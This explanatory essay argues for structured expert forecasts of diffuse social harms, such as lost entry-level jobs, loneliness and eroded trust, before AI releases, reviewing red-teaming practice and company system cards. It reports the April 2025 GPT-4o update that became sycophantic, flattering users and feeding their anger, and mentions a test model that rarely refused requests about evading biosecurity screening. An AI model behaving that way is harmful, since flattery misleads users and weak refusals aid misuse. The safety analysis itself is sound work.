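# Asking Domain Experts to Forecast the Social Harms of an AI Model Before Its Release

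## Diffuse harms and why tests of a model do not show them

Expert forecasting before release is a proposed addition to the checks that AI companies run on a new model. The company would ask domain experts, meaning experts in the fields where harms might occur, to forecast the model's effects. A labour economist might estimate how the release will affect entry-level hiring, and a psychiatrist might estimate how many people will come to depend on a chatbot for companionship. Whoever decides on the release would see these forecasts before deciding.

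One reason to ask domain experts for forecasts is that the tests companies already run are fairly good at catching a bad answer but poor at catching a harm that builds up from millions of acceptable ones.

### Between training and release

Initial training produces a model that can write, program and answer questions, but is awkward to use and will produce nearly anything. Developers then train it further to follow instructions and refuse some requests. They also add filters and monitoring, and test the model at several stages. When they release it, they usually publish a system card, a document reporting how they tested the model and what they found.

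Much of this testing uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a scoring rule. A benchmark covers the harms its designers thought of, and *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) points out that benchmark scores cannot show whether those are the harms that occur after release.

Red teaming is more open-ended. It is a structured effort to find flaws in a system by probing it, often as an adversary would. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical challenge* (Gillespie, Shaw and colleagues, 2024) traces the term to US military exercises of the Cold War, in which some troops played the Soviet enemy. Computer security later adopted the term. With AI models, it mostly means trying to provoke the model into hateful, dangerous or false output before a user does. *Red-Teaming in the Public Interest* (Singh, Blili-Hamelin and colleagues) reduces the usual exercise to four steps: gather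 a group of critical thinkers, give them access to the system, invite them to draw out bad behaviour, and analyse what they found. Participants nearly always draw out this behaviour by typing prompts.

The testers give the company a set of records. *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems* (Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) lists what a record usually contains: the prompt and the model's output (or a whole conversation), a category, a risk level on a scale such as low, medium and high, and notes on how the tester chose that level. Staff then decide whether the output breaks an existing policy, and turn some of the prompts into automated tests. The set can be large. Anthropic released one of 38,961 attacks, according to *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues).

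Red teaming finds real problems. Red teamers discovered that OpenAI's GPT-4o sometimes answered in an imitation of the user's voice, and the company built safeguards against it. Red teaming also has weaknesses that better management could fix. Feffer and colleagues describe testers on a time limit who kept returning to whichever kind of harm was easiest to produce. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (2026) criticizes exercises for stopping once harmful content appears, with rarely any check on what the same person could have done with an ordinary web search. Even with more time and better comparisons, the evidence would still consist of individual outputs or conversations that somebody can read and rate, and some harms do not show up in any one of them.

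### What makes a harm diffuse

A diffuse harm consists of many small effects on many people and becomes visible only in aggregate and after wide use. Tests of a model do not show such harms mainly because no single output or incident constitutes one.

A discrete harm, by contrast, has a victim, an act and a moment. Most people picture this kind when they hear the word "harm", and *AI Harms are Societal, Not Just Individual* (2022) argues that Western ideas of harm often focus on it. A rare catastrophe, such as a pandemic from an engineered pathogen, is also a discrete harm. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) distinguishes such "decisive" events from "accumulative" risks, in which smaller social damage builds up until it crosses a threshold. A diffuse harm need not end in catastrophe, as accumulative risk in that sense does. For example, if graduate hiring ran two percent lower for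 ten years, that would be a diffuse harm but not a catastrophe.

A harm can be gradual without being diffuse. *Affective AI Safety* (2026) describes emotional harms that arise over many exchanges even though no single output was necessarily wrong. One person's growing dependence on a chatbot fits that description, but it is a harm to one user, and a clinician with access to the patient and the chat history could document it. A harm is diffuse when its effect on each person is too small or too uncertain to establish, so only comparing whole populations reveals it.

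In *Beyond the individual*, the legal scholar Nathalie Smuha (2021) separates individual harm, collective harm (the sum of harms to a group's members) and societal harm, which damages an interest everybody shares, such as the rule of law. These categories depend on whose interest is harmed, while "diffuse" describes how the harm is made up, so lost jobs and lost trust in courts can both be diffuse. Smuha's explanation of why nobody complains also applies to diffuse harms. Often the person does not know about the harm or cannot prove its cause, and often it is too small to be worth a fight. A witness before a Canadian parliamentary committee (quoted on openparliament.ca) gave the example of a biased hiring system. A rejected applicant can hardly know whether bias was the reason, though the overall results may clearly show bias against the group.

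If a chatbot encourages a user to kill himself, that is a discrete harm, about the worst a transcript can contain, and testers look for it specifically. A slight rise in loneliness among tens of millions of people, because an evening with a chatbot is easier to arrange than an evening with a friend, would be a diffuse harm. Every conversation may be kind and may even help at the time. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (Li, Jiang and Liu, 2026) cites studies in which users of AI companions felt briefly less lonely after using them. The harm, if there is one, comes from the evenings users did not spend with friends, which transcripts do not show. It is also hard to attribute to the chatbot, since isolation may lead people to use chatbots as well as result from using them.

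*Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response* (2026) cites an OpenAI figure that about 500,000 ChatGPT users a week show risk factors for psychosis, mania or suicidal thinking. OpenAI can find and count those conversations, but the chatbot's effect on the users' distress is diffuse, because reading the conversations will not show how many of these people would have been better or worse off without the chatbot.

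The split between discrete and diffuse harms is clearer with faked media. *Sociotechnical Safety Evaluation of Generative AI Systems* (Weidinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of an AI-generated image that led several news outlets to report an explosion at the Pentagon in 2023, and the US stock market briefly dipped. That was a discrete harm, whereas a general fall in trust in the news is diffuse and affects people who never saw a fake, including those who stop believing true reports. Scale alone does not make a harm diffuse, however. At the peak of one episode, users of the chatbot Grok produced about 6,700 non-consensual images an hour, according to *Designing escalation criteria for international AI incident response*. Each image wronged somebody, so these were many discrete harms. Incident rules that assess one case at a time may still underrate them, but a tester could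 have found the problem with a single prompt.

Harms from banks that all rely on the same model are the hardest to classify. If the model misreads some piece of news and the banks all sell at once, the market crashes. The crash is sudden, large and datable, so it does not meet the definition of a diffuse harm, even though no test of the model could have revealed how many other banks were using it. The harm is diffuse if the banks instead use the model to screen loan applications and it slightly undervalues people with irregular incomes. An applicant rejected by one bank could once have tried another, but now that bank rejects them too. Weidinger and colleagues mention a related harm, a growing sameness in knowledge and creative work that comes from "algorithmic monocultures", among the effects that may emerge only at large scale.

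### From a phone call to a job that nobody advertises

The loss of entry-level work is the clearest example of the limits of testing a model. A test can show that a model is able to handle customer-service calls, but not the later steps by which it might lead companies to hire fewer people.

1. The model can deal with the call. A tester can observe this completely. Ray, Dhandhania and colleagues (2026), in *τ-Voice*, built a simulated caller with an accent, street noise and a habit of interrupting, and gave voice agents 278 tasks such as exchanging a jigsaw puzzle or changing a flight. They scored each call mainly by whether the company's database ended up in the right state. The best score rose from 30% in August 2025 to 67% in April 2026, according to Sierra's *𝜏-voice* page; Sierra sells customer-service AI and runs the benchmark.

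2. The call costs less than a person would. This is not in the transcript, but a tester with a price list can work out most of it. *Where will call center workers go*, a post on the forum LessWrong, puts a human-handled call at $2 to $10 and expects an AI one to cost pennies.

3. Firms adopt the model and keep it. That depends on managers, contracts and callers. The same post notes that consumers strongly prefer dealing with humans, and that some companies let their call-centre staff go and rehired them shortly after.

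4. The firms need fewer hours of human work. They will if the number of calls stays fixed. If cheaper calls lead them to offer more support, or if staff with AI tools become worth more to them, they may not. Some of the economists in Fortune (2026) expect AI to raise productivity and employment with it.

5. The firms hire fewer people. They might instead hire in other places. Emma Harrington of the University of Virginia told Fortune that labour becomes easier to trade between countries as language barriers fall, so a job could move abroad without disappearing.

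6. The people who would have taken those jobs end up worse off than they would otherwise have been. If they find equally good work, there is little harm to speak of.

The transcript covers only the first step. Every step from adoption onward depends on what happens in the world, and two of them could plausibly go the other way. The person harmed may never have spoken to the model and may not know that anything happened, because a firm that needs fewer trainees simply does not advertise the positions. This harm also arises when the model works well, whereas red teamers look for failures. The model is most likely to replace workers who take the kinds of calls it handles perfectly, and no tester would give such a call a severity rating.

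Companies could test more widely, to some extent. Li and colleagues want studies that follow users over time, and a company could run one on loneliness with volunteers before release. *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* (2025) recommends that testers examine whole systems as well as models. Weidinger and colleagues propose three layers of evaluation: what the model can do, what happens when people use it, and what it does to the economy and society around it. But no company can create a labour market to test a model in. Weidinger and colleagues acknowledge that even the direct effects in the third layer may not be known until after release, and suggest that forecasts, or experience with comparable technologies, can give a first idea.

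Published documents suggest that companies have done little to assess the social impact of their models. In *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025) scored 186 release reports from developers on how much detail they gave about social impact, from 0 for none to 3 for a full account. The average was 0.77, against 2.64 for evaluations by outsiders. These scores measure reporting, so a company may have tested more than it published. But they cover only comparatively easy matters, such as bias, privacy and energy use, which a developer can often assess without knowing how people will use the model. The researchers excluded effects on jobs, trust and inequality because those depend on deployment.

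Companies' filings to investors also rarely cover diffuse harms. In *Whose Risks Count?*, Allmendinger, Bogucka and colleagues (2026) matched 1,901 AI incidents to the risks that the companies involved had disclosed to the US securities regulator. The companies had disclosed the relevant type of risk for 67% of system failures, but for only 2% of harms to social systems such as the information ecosystem or democratic processes. Companies are legally required to disclose only risks that matter to investors, which explains much of this gap. Securities law therefore gives them no reason to look for other risks.

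### Four things to ask an expert for

"Consult the experts" can mean several different requests, and it matters a lot which one a company makes.

A company can ask an expert to find a flaw in a model, as when scientists checked OpenAI's o1 models on biological experiment protocols. The result is easy to verify because someone else can rerun the prompt the same day.

A developer can ask experts to name possible harms. An economist, for example, might point out that firms tend to stop hiring trainees well before they lay anyone off. Such answers are valuable because nobody can estimate the chance of a harm that nobody has thought of. But experts run little risk of being proved wrong, because a harm that never happens may still have been possible.

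An expert can be asked for the probability that employment in a particular occupation will fall by a stated amount before a stated date. The expert's answer can be wrong, but one forecast proves little about the expert's accuracy, because events with a 10% chance do sometimes happen. With many forecasts, anyone can check whether the events an expert called 80% likely happened about 80% of the time.

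Experts can also judge how bad an outcome would be. Two economists may agree on how many jobs will be lost but disagree on whether cheaper service makes up for the losses. That disagreement is partly about values, so later statistics will not settle it. Red teamers' risk levels are mostly judgments of severity, often combined with an unstated guess about likelihood.

The probability is the only one of the four that can be scored against events. That is why the proposal relies on expert elicitation, a planned procedure for obtaining experts' judgments, usually as probabilities or ranges, about quantities that nobody can yet measure. The organisers fix the questions in advance, ask every expert the same ones and keep the answers. The results would fit naturally in an impact assessment, a documented study of a decision's likely effects on people or the environment, made before the decision is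 taken. In 2021, Smuha urged European lawmakers to borrow mandatory assessments of this kind from environmental law and apply them to AI.

### The argument in four premises

The case for expert forecasting depends on all four premises below. If a structured procedure added nothing, a company should still consult some economists but could skip the procedure. Even excellent answers would be of little use to the people deciding on the release if those answers arrived after it.

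1. Some harms of a release are diffuse and do not show up in tests of the model. The most serious doubt is that such harms may belong to the industry as a whole, so that holding back any one model would barely change them.

2. Experts know something that predicts these harms. Against this, knowledge of how a labour market or a patient behaved in the past may be little help with a technology that has no close precedent.

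3. Structured methods extract that knowledge better than informal consultation does. They may instead put tidy numbers on a blind spot that all the experts share, which no way of combining their answers can remove.

4. The result can reach the release decision in time to matter. A company that loses money with every week of delay, and fears that a rival will release first, has strong reasons to commission the forecast late or to ignore it.

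## How AI companies have used experts before release

OpenAI has brought in outside experts to test major models since 2022, and by 2023 economists were among them. Their job was mostly to find flaws. When OpenAI asked outsiders to forecast a wider effect of a release, it chose them for their forecasting records and ran the exercise separately from the testing.

### Economists and forecasters for GPT-4

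OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023. In between, it engaged more than 50 outside experts. Some worked in fields such as cybersecurity, chemistry and nuclear risk, and others in economics, law, education and healthcare. OpenAI asked them to probe the model, try to break it and give general feedback. It described their work in a system card appended to the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023).

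OpenAI acknowledged the group's biases. It had chosen people for their research or industry experience, so they tended to be highly educated, and they typically had ties to English-speaking Western countries. It also thought that its way of finding them favoured risks that already concerned academics and AI companies. This is a problem for forecasting diffuse harms, because a group recruited this way will probably focus on the same risks as its recruiters and overlook the same ones.

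In the weapons testing, the experts picked questions that someone building a weapon might ask, then looked for answers with GPT-4 and with ordinary search engines. GPT-4 sometimes saved several hours without any loss of accuracy. OpenAI noted that the exercise was not meant to estimate how likely anyone was to use the model to build a weapon, and nobody asked the experts for that probability.

In the card's section on economic impacts, OpenAI expected GPT-4 to affect even jobs that require years of education, such as legal services, and listed lost jobs, lower wages and unequal access among the possible results. It also said that because ChatGPT gives one answer per question, everyone who asks for the best bagel place in New York may hear the same name, which could make leading businesses harder to compete with.

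None of these expectations came with a probability, a size or a date. The statement that automation "could result in workforce displacement" is true whether ten people or ten million lose their jobs, so an economist rereading the section today could not mark it right or wrong. OpenAI did say it was investing in surveys and experiments to monitor the effects after release.

OpenAI worried that launching GPT-4 would speed up a race between developers, in which safety standards slip as companies try to keep up with each other. No test of GPT-4 could reveal this effect, because it would be spread across the whole industry. So OpenAI recruited forecasters and asked them how changes to the launch, such as its timing, its publicity or the way the company made money from the model, would affect concrete signs of racing. These were conditional forecasts, meaning forecasts of an outcome given that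 some condition holds. OpenAI chose superforecasters, people with a proven record of high accuracy in forecasting competitions, regardless of their field. They predicted that waiting another six months would reduce racing, and that a quieter launch than GPT-3's would too.

This is quite close to what supporters of expert forecasting want. OpenAI then launched without the extra six months, and the card's account of the exercise does not explain why. OpenAI partly explains its approach to publicity by noting that it had learned from recent launches that keeping quiet does little good when the public can easily try a striking new ability. The account also omits how many forecasters took part, which signs of racing they considered, how large a reduction they expected and how sure they were. Without those details, nobody can score the forecasts.

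Readers of the card cannot tell what difference the forecasts made, but it would be unfair to conclude that OpenAI ignored them. The company said that fear of racing was one reason it had already spent six months on safety work before launching, and the forecasts may have influenced smaller choices. It also called the method experimental. OpenAI had economists on hand for the same launch, but the section on economic impacts includes no forecast from them.

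### Where an economist's question drops out

OpenAI later published a white paper on how it runs external red teaming. Suppose a labour economist takes part in one of these exercises and wants to know whether law firms will hire fewer junior staff after the model is released.

According to Ahmad and colleagues, a company's own staff usually make the first decisions about what to test, because they know the early test results and what the model is likely to be good at. Ideally, they give each area a starting hypothesis about what the risk is, who would suffer from it and who or what would cause it. They then look for experts in those areas, so an economist is likely to be invited only if the staff have chosen an area that calls for one. The white paper's long sample list of areas includes medicine, privacy, elections, persuasion, weapons and hacking, but not jobs or the economy. Law is on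 the list, but the sample questions are about how capable the model is at legal work, whether it is overconfident and whether it makes up citations. A lawyer recruited to answer them would be checking the model's legal work rather than forecasting its effects on society.

Outside testers can add to the list once they arrive, so an economist brought in for another reason could still raise the question. OpenAI can give testers an early snapshot without safeguards, a later version with some or all of them, or the finished product. Each has drawbacks. An early snapshot, for example, shows what the model can do without restraints, but it is awkward to use and the findings may be out of date by launch. The economist would need more than any version of the model, because hiring at law firms will also depend on the model's price, which legal software includes it, and whether clients accept its work.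 Ahmad and colleagues mention giving testers descriptions of the model, the product and its safeguards, but don't mention prices or sales plans.

The instructions are less of an obstacle, because OpenAI often lets testers explore freely when it is looking for new kinds of risk. The economist could use that freedom to think about the model's effects on hiring.

The economist would have trouble recording the worry about junior lawyers, because the usual record is built around a prompt and an output. The economist could ask the model to draft a contract and attach the result, but the draft would probably be good, and a good draft does not look like a finding. The worry would end up in the notes, if it were recorded at all.

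After that, OpenAI tries to turn findings into automated tests. Red teamers had found gaps in how the image generator DALL-E 3 handled misleading, sexual and self-harm images. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many more prompts like theirs, then used a GPT-4 classifier to check that the system refused or adequately rewrote the requests that broke its rules. This is a sensible way to reuse the work of expensive experts, but it needs a prompt to start from, so it can't be applied to a remark about the job market.

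Inviting more economists would not achieve much unless the company also changed the form they fill in, which would take little effort. Ahmad and colleagues do not present red teaming as a complete method, and they list research on the impacts of AI as a separate tool.

Testing a model before release can also create a conflict of interest, because early access may give testers an unfair advantage in research or business. This conflict could be worse for economists than for chemists. Someone who knows months ahead which kinds of office work a model can do could profit from that knowledge in the stock market.

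### Asking biologists to fill in a survey

OpenAI has since adopted a method that looks more like expert elicitation. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) describes "subject-matter expert probing", in which specialists use a model on realistic tasks from their field and then answer a survey about it. OpenAI distinguishes this from red teaming, which aims to stress test particular safeguards.

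Before releasing ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5, OpenAI gave a panel of biology experts a version of the model that answers any request, however harmful. The experts made up their own scenarios, worked through them from beginning to end, and scored how much the model would help someone like themselves and how much it would help a novice. The company wanted to know whether a motivated beginner could get materially closer to doing the work competently. The results were part of its overall assessment for both releases.

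This trial has some of what a forecasting panel needs, since the experts answer in numbers and the company keeps the answers. But they score how useful the model is now, in scenarios they invented, so no later event will show that a biologist's score was too high. To get a forecast, the company would have to ask about something that will or will not happen, such as whether a stated share of university biology labs will report using the model to plan experiments by a certain date. For a diffuse harm, the experts would also need to predict behaviour outside their own trial of the model, which is a different skill from judging its laboratory advice.

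OpenAI also set a useful precedent for reporting how it responded to expert advice. For its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, the company tried to estimate the worst that a malicious user could do by retraining them. Few outsiders could afford to repeat the experiment, so OpenAI asked outside experts to review its methods and results over several weeks. It then published which of their recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. The GPT-4 card has no such list for the forecasters' recommendations, so readers don't know why OpenAI did not wait another six months.

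OpenAI offers to pay outside assessors and says the payment never depends on the result. Assessors sign confidentiality agreements, and contract excerpts OpenAI has published require them to submit their work for written approval before publication. Anything they discover by using an unreleased model counts as confidential. There are decent reasons for these terms, since a report on a biological weakness could help an attacker. But the same terms would let a company withhold an economist's forecast of job losses because it might be embarrassing, even though publishing it wouldn't help an attacker.

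### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

In April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days because the model had become sycophantic. It flattered users, endorsed their doubts, fed their anger and encouraged impulsive decisions. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) candidly explains how the problem got past OpenAI's pre-release checks.

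The update combined several changes that had each looked like an improvement. One was to train the model partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers. Users sometimes prefer the more agreeable answer, and OpenAI believes the changes together weakened the main training signal that had limited sycophancy.

Before the launch, the automated tests generally looked good. OpenAI had also run an A/B test, in which a small number of users get the new version and the company compares their ratings and usage with everyone else's. Those users seemed to like it. But some of the staff whose job is to spend a lot of time talking to each new model, which the company calls a "vibe check", said that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. They did not explicitly flag sycophancy, and some were more concerned about its tone and style.

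A few people had a bad feeling about an update with good results, and OpenAI had to decide whether to hold it back. It released the update, starting on Thursday 24 April and finishing the next day. By Sunday something was clearly wrong. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the old version of the model, which took about a day. The company has since called the launch the wrong decision.

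This case is some evidence that companies should listen to experts before a release, but it is not proof. The people who doubted the update were internal specialists in model behaviour, whom OpenAI describes as experienced model designers. They were not psychiatrists, and they gave their warning without identifying the fault or predicting how the update would affect anyone.

An ordinary test could also have caught the fault. In a footnote to the 2023 GPT-4 card, OpenAI described models' tendency to repeat a user's preferred answer, which it called sycophancy, and noted that it can get worse as models grow. Two years later the company had research projects on related problems, such as emotional reliance, but none of its release tests tracked sycophancy. Excessive flattery is visible in a transcript, so OpenAI did not need to forecast diffuse harms, such as millions of people becoming slightly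 more certain of their worst ideas if the update had stayed up for a year, to know that it should not release the model.

The way OpenAI weighed its evidence is still relevant to diffuse harms. It had a worry that nobody had quantified and data on a different question, whether users liked the model, and it relied on the data. If one tester had estimated a 30% chance that the company would have to withdraw the update within a month, the people deciding might still have launched it, but they would have had to argue against the estimate. OpenAI could also have started recording how accurate its testers' forecasts were. It had released five major updates to GPT-4o in under a year, which is too few to show who forecasts well but enough to start a record.

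The quick withdrawal, however, is a fair argument against putting much effort into forecasts. OpenAI learned from two days of watching real users what it had not learned from its tests, and the damage was probably limited. Releasing a model, watching how people use it and withdrawing it if necessary may be the best approach for some harms. It would not work for a slow fall in hiring or a gradual rise in loneliness, because neither would be visible within days.

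OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy, sometimes let volunteers try a model early, and treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the evidence is qualitative and the A/B test looks good. It also said that one of its biggest lessons was how many people had started to ask ChatGPT for deeply personal advice, which it had seen less of even a year before. A psychologist or sociologist might well have predicted this change in how people use ChatGPT without seeing any output from the new version.

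### What companies test for in late 2026

By autumn 2026, release testing covered more of the problems that come up in personal conversations. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports scores for how the model handles emotional reliance in users under 18, along with self-harm and eating disorders. It also has a section on mental health tests with simulated users. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), published a month later, adds the benchmark MentalHealthBench. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 includes user wellbeing among its test areas.

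These tests rate what the model does in a conversation. OpenAI warns that its scores for young users come from deliberately difficult cases and do not estimate how often the behaviour occurs in normal use. Anyone forecasting how many teenagers will come to rely on the chatbot would need that frequency, and would also have to judge what those teenagers would have done without it.

Effects on jobs or on trust in institutions are less prominent. The first nine sections of OpenAI's Astra card cover subjects such as jailbreaks, health, hallucinations and alignment, and none of their headings mentions the economy or society. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) tracks capabilities in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, goes through Anthropic's November card under headings that include biological threats, hacking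 and malicious influence campaigns. Headings are weak evidence, since a few economic forecasts could sit under any of them, but they give some idea of which risks the companies organise their release decisions around.

OpenAI forecasts misbehaviour by the model in the Astra card, under a heading that includes the word "forecasting". It simulated more than 54,000 coding tasks of the kind its own staff give to the model, and Astra received roughly half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. A company that monitors its models in use can fairly soon compare such a forecast with what happens. OpenAI already makes forecasts before a release about a subject on which it holds nearly all the data, but it holds much less of the data on law firms.

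Outside specialists can also still get a model changed shortly before launch. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives the dates for one biosecurity assessment:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 26 October | SecureBio receives access |
| 30 October | It delivers preliminary findings |
| 6 November | OpenAI supplies updated versions |
| 13 November | SecureBio delivers its final report |
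| 17 November | OpenAI releases the model |

SecureBio tested an early version of OpenAI's model with the company's separate biological filters switched off and found that it rarely refused requests about evading screening. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied a version that refused every request in the test.

A panel of economists on the same timetable would have about three weeks, with a first answer due after four days. That is tight but may be feasible, especially if the panel started before the model was ready. Acting on the forecast would be harder. OpenAI could fix missing refusals by changing the model, but if economists forecast a fall in the hiring of junior lawyers, the model may be working as intended. The company would then have options such as delaying the release, raising the price or warning people, and it has commercial reasons to dislike all of them.

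The pace of launches makes this worse. David Robinson, who led the safety reports for 12 OpenAI launches, resigned and published an essay about it in October 2026. According to The News International's *OpenAI safety leader who led 12 launch reports quits* (2026), he thinks staff who hurry from launch to launch cannot be careful enough. The company's answer is that it is still improving how it handles safety and security. If Robinson is right about the company's existing tests, it will be hard to find time for a new kind of assessment with less certain results.

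### Economists on the payroll

Companies also study social effects separately from testing any particular model. OpenAI says its Expert Council on Well-Being and AI and its network of physicians help guide its work on mental health. Their advice could be valuable, but it is hard to score.

Anthropic has built up more of its own research. Anthropic's *Economics* says that its economists run an index of how people use AI across the economy, publish studies and scenarios, and pay for outside research. Another team measures how Claude affects the way people think, work and relate to each other, and Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* says that the team's findings lead to changes in the model and to new tests. This is one of the few ways that research on society can change a model, although it starts with people who are already using one. In June 2026 the company promised $200 million for research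 on AI's economic impact, according to ABC News' *Anthropic pledges $200M to research AI's economic impact* (2026).

In-house economists have a big advantage over outsiders because they can see how customers use the product and may know what is coming next. They also work for a company with a stake in the answer, which could bias their forecasts in either direction. A forecast of large job losses might attract regulators' attention, but investors and customers might also take it as evidence that the product can replace expensive staff. A company might therefore prefer to predict large effects from AI in general and small effects from the model it is about to release.

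In July 2026 the economist Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, joined Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which is meant to provide a check on how the company develops and deploys AI. According to Anthropic's (2026) announcement of the appointment, the trustees own no shares in the company and are independent of its management and investors. The trust also comments at the end of a yearly public benefit report, in which Anthropic (2026) assesses its own progress on matters such as spreading the benefits of AI. The trustees would be a natural audience for a forecast made before a release, though the yearly report is not such a forecast.

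In a talk covered by The Harvard Crimson's *Anthropic Chief Economist Says Company Is Exploring Ways to Steer AI* (2026), Peter McCrory said he wanted to help Anthropic understand the effects of its own decisions, including where public benefit and commercial interest conflict. His team is looking into whether the company can steer its technology towards assisting workers instead of replacing them, though he said he did not know whether this was possible. His talk went beyond promoting the product, as he also predicted a wider gap between high and low earners because well-paid workers have been the main ones to take up AI.

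The economist Jason Furman, who moderated the talk, ended it by saying he hoped McCrory would come back and say which of his forecasts had been wrong, and why. An in-house team could do this for every major release by writing down its forecasts beforehand and publishing them with the outcomes a year or two later. Its members would still have a conflict of interest, but outsiders could check whether their errors tended to favour the company.

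## Turning a social harm into a question that can be answered

McCrory can say which of his forecasts were wrong, as Furman asked, only if they were specific enough to be proved wrong. "AI will hurt young workers" is too vague, because some young workers will have a bad year whatever happens. To score a forecast, organisers have to turn the worry into a question with one correct answer, which usually means leaving part of the worry out.

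### The parts of an answerable question

A question is answerable if two people who disagree about AI would still agree on its answer once the forecast date has passed. The organisers therefore have to name an indicator, a source for the figures, a date and a population, and word the question so that it leaves little room for interpretation.

Karger, Kuusela and colleagues (2026), in *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI*, asked economists and others to forecast the US labour force participation rate at the beginning of 2030. The rate is the share of people aged 16 or over living in the US who have a job or are looking for one, excluding active-duty members of the armed forces and people in institutions such as prisons and nursing homes. The figures come from the US Bureau of Labor Statistics. Forecasters who expected nobody to be left in this population were instructed to enter 0% and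 explain why.

Some questions also need a fallback in case the source for their answer disappears. The question about how many working hours involve generative AI relies on researchers at the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis repeating a survey. If they don't, the Forecasting Research Institute, which helped run the study, will appoint experts to choose a substitute. The question about AI's share of US electricity is harder to settle because no official figure exists. If no credible report appears, at least three experts will help decide the answer, so forecasters are partly predicting what those experts will think.

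Even careful organisers can word a question badly. One question asked what share of national wealth the richest 10% of individuals would own, but the explanation underneath was about households. The study reports the mistake in a footnote.

### What is lost when trust becomes a number

Suppose a company fears that its new video model will erode public trust. A panel could forecast what share of American adults will say in a named 2028 survey that they trust the news at least a fair amount. That question can be answered, but it leaves out much of what people mean by "erosion of trust".

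A fall in the figure might be a good thing. If a news site starts publishing invented stories and its readers stop believing it, measured trust falls but the readers are better off. A steady average could hide a serious problem if half the country came to trust the news more and the other half less. The survey also records what people say about themselves, and someone may tell an interviewer that they trust the news but then ignore a flood warning because the footage looks fake.

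Karger and colleagues' question about life satisfaction has similar limits. It relies on a survey in which about 1,000 Americans rate their lives from 0 to 10, and the published figure averages three years of answers. Economists' median forecast for 2050 was 6.7 if AI progresses slowly and 6.5 if it progresses rapidly. A rise in loneliness among a few million people could easily go unnoticed in that average, and if the average did fall, nobody could tell from it whether loneliness was the reason.

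Using several indicators helps. For trust, a panel might also forecast how many people follow evacuation orders, or how many can tell true reports from false ones in a test. The organisers should also keep a plain description of the harm next to the numbers. Otherwise the people deciding on the release may see no change in a survey and conclude that nothing is wrong.

### A letter, a poll and a survey

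In 2026 economists gave their views on AI in at least three forms, and only one of them produced forecasts that anyone can score.

In July, Stanford University's Digital Economy Lab published a four-sentence open letter warning that AI "may become radically more powerful over the next 10 years". It said this "could" transform the economy, bringing risks such as large-scale job losses and benefits such as higher living standards, and called on leaders to steer AI to complement people. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed, including 16 Nobel laureates according to ABC News' *Economists say 'we must act now' on AI's economic impact* (2026), or 15 according to BNN Bloomberg's *Over 200 experts call for urgent action to tackle AI's economic impact* (2026).

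The letter is good evidence that many prominent economists take the subject seriously, but it is not much use as a forecast. Because the letter uses the word "may", an economist who thinks mass unemployment has a 5% chance could sign it as honestly as one who thinks it has a 60% chance. Neither would be proved wrong if nothing dramatic happened by 2036.

In September the Clark Center at the University of Chicago polled a panel of finance professors about the financial risk from the huge sums that companies are investing in AI (*AI Risks*, 2026). Chicago Booth Review's *Does the Economy Have Too Much Riding on AI?* reports some of their answers. Steve Kaplan agreed that this investment puts the wider economy at risk, but thought the likely benefits made it an extremely favourable gamble. Loretta Mester also agreed, and pointed to the debt that big providers of computing power have taken on.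 John Cochrane disagreed, though he accepted that a big bet was under way. Kaplan and Mester may have had different probabilities in mind when they agreed, and nobody had to say what would count as the risk coming true.

The centre has tried to make its polls more precise. Clark Center's *Finance Panel* explains that since 2022 "substantial" has meant an effect large enough to matter for the behaviour involved. Readers still have to judge how large that is. In an earlier poll, described in Clark Center's *AI and Growth*, 46% of the US panel, weighted by confidence, agreed or strongly agreed that AI would substantially increase growth in income per person over ten years, and 47% were uncertain. An economist who answered "uncertain" might have put the probability at 50%, or might not have thought about the question much.

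According to the Clark Center's *A New Kind of AI Worry*, the centre also asked the finance panel a conditional question: if an AI productivity boom happened within five years, would it substantially reduce the share prices of firms with many white-collar staff? The question would be close to one that anyone could score if it named a share index and a percentage.

Polls like these are cheap, and a professor can answer one in a few minutes. The survey by Karger and colleagues took participants about eight hours on average, and the organisers paid the experts $100 an hour, but it produced numerical forecasts with specific dates.

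### What the economists forecast

The survey ran from October 2025 to February 2026. The final sample had 69 economists, 52 AI industry and policy experts, 38 superforecasters and 401 members of the public.

Karger and colleagues described three levels that AI might reach by the end of 2030. In the slow scenario, a company that adds AI to its customer service team can expect it to resolve most complaints. In the moderate scenario, the company could probably replace nearly the whole team if its customers did not object in principle. In the rapid scenario, no human customer service agent can outperform AI. The scenarios cover research, software, creative work and robots in similar terms. They describe what AI can do about as cheaply and reliably as a professional, but not how many people use it.

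The organisers turned the scenarios into an answerable question by asking which one a panel of experts would choose at the end of 2030 as the closest match to reality. Economists on average gave the slow scenario a 39% chance, the moderate one 47% and the rapid one 14%. Superforecasters gave the rapid scenario 13%, and the public gave it 18%.

Participants then forecast each economic indicator several times. They gave an unconditional forecast, which takes everything they believe into account, and a conditional forecast for each scenario. These are the economists' median answers:

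| US indicator | Earlier value | 2030, unconditional | 2030, rapid AI | 2050, unconditional | 2050, rapid AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly economic growth | 2.4% (2021–2025) | 2.5% | 3.3% | 2.5% | 3.5% |
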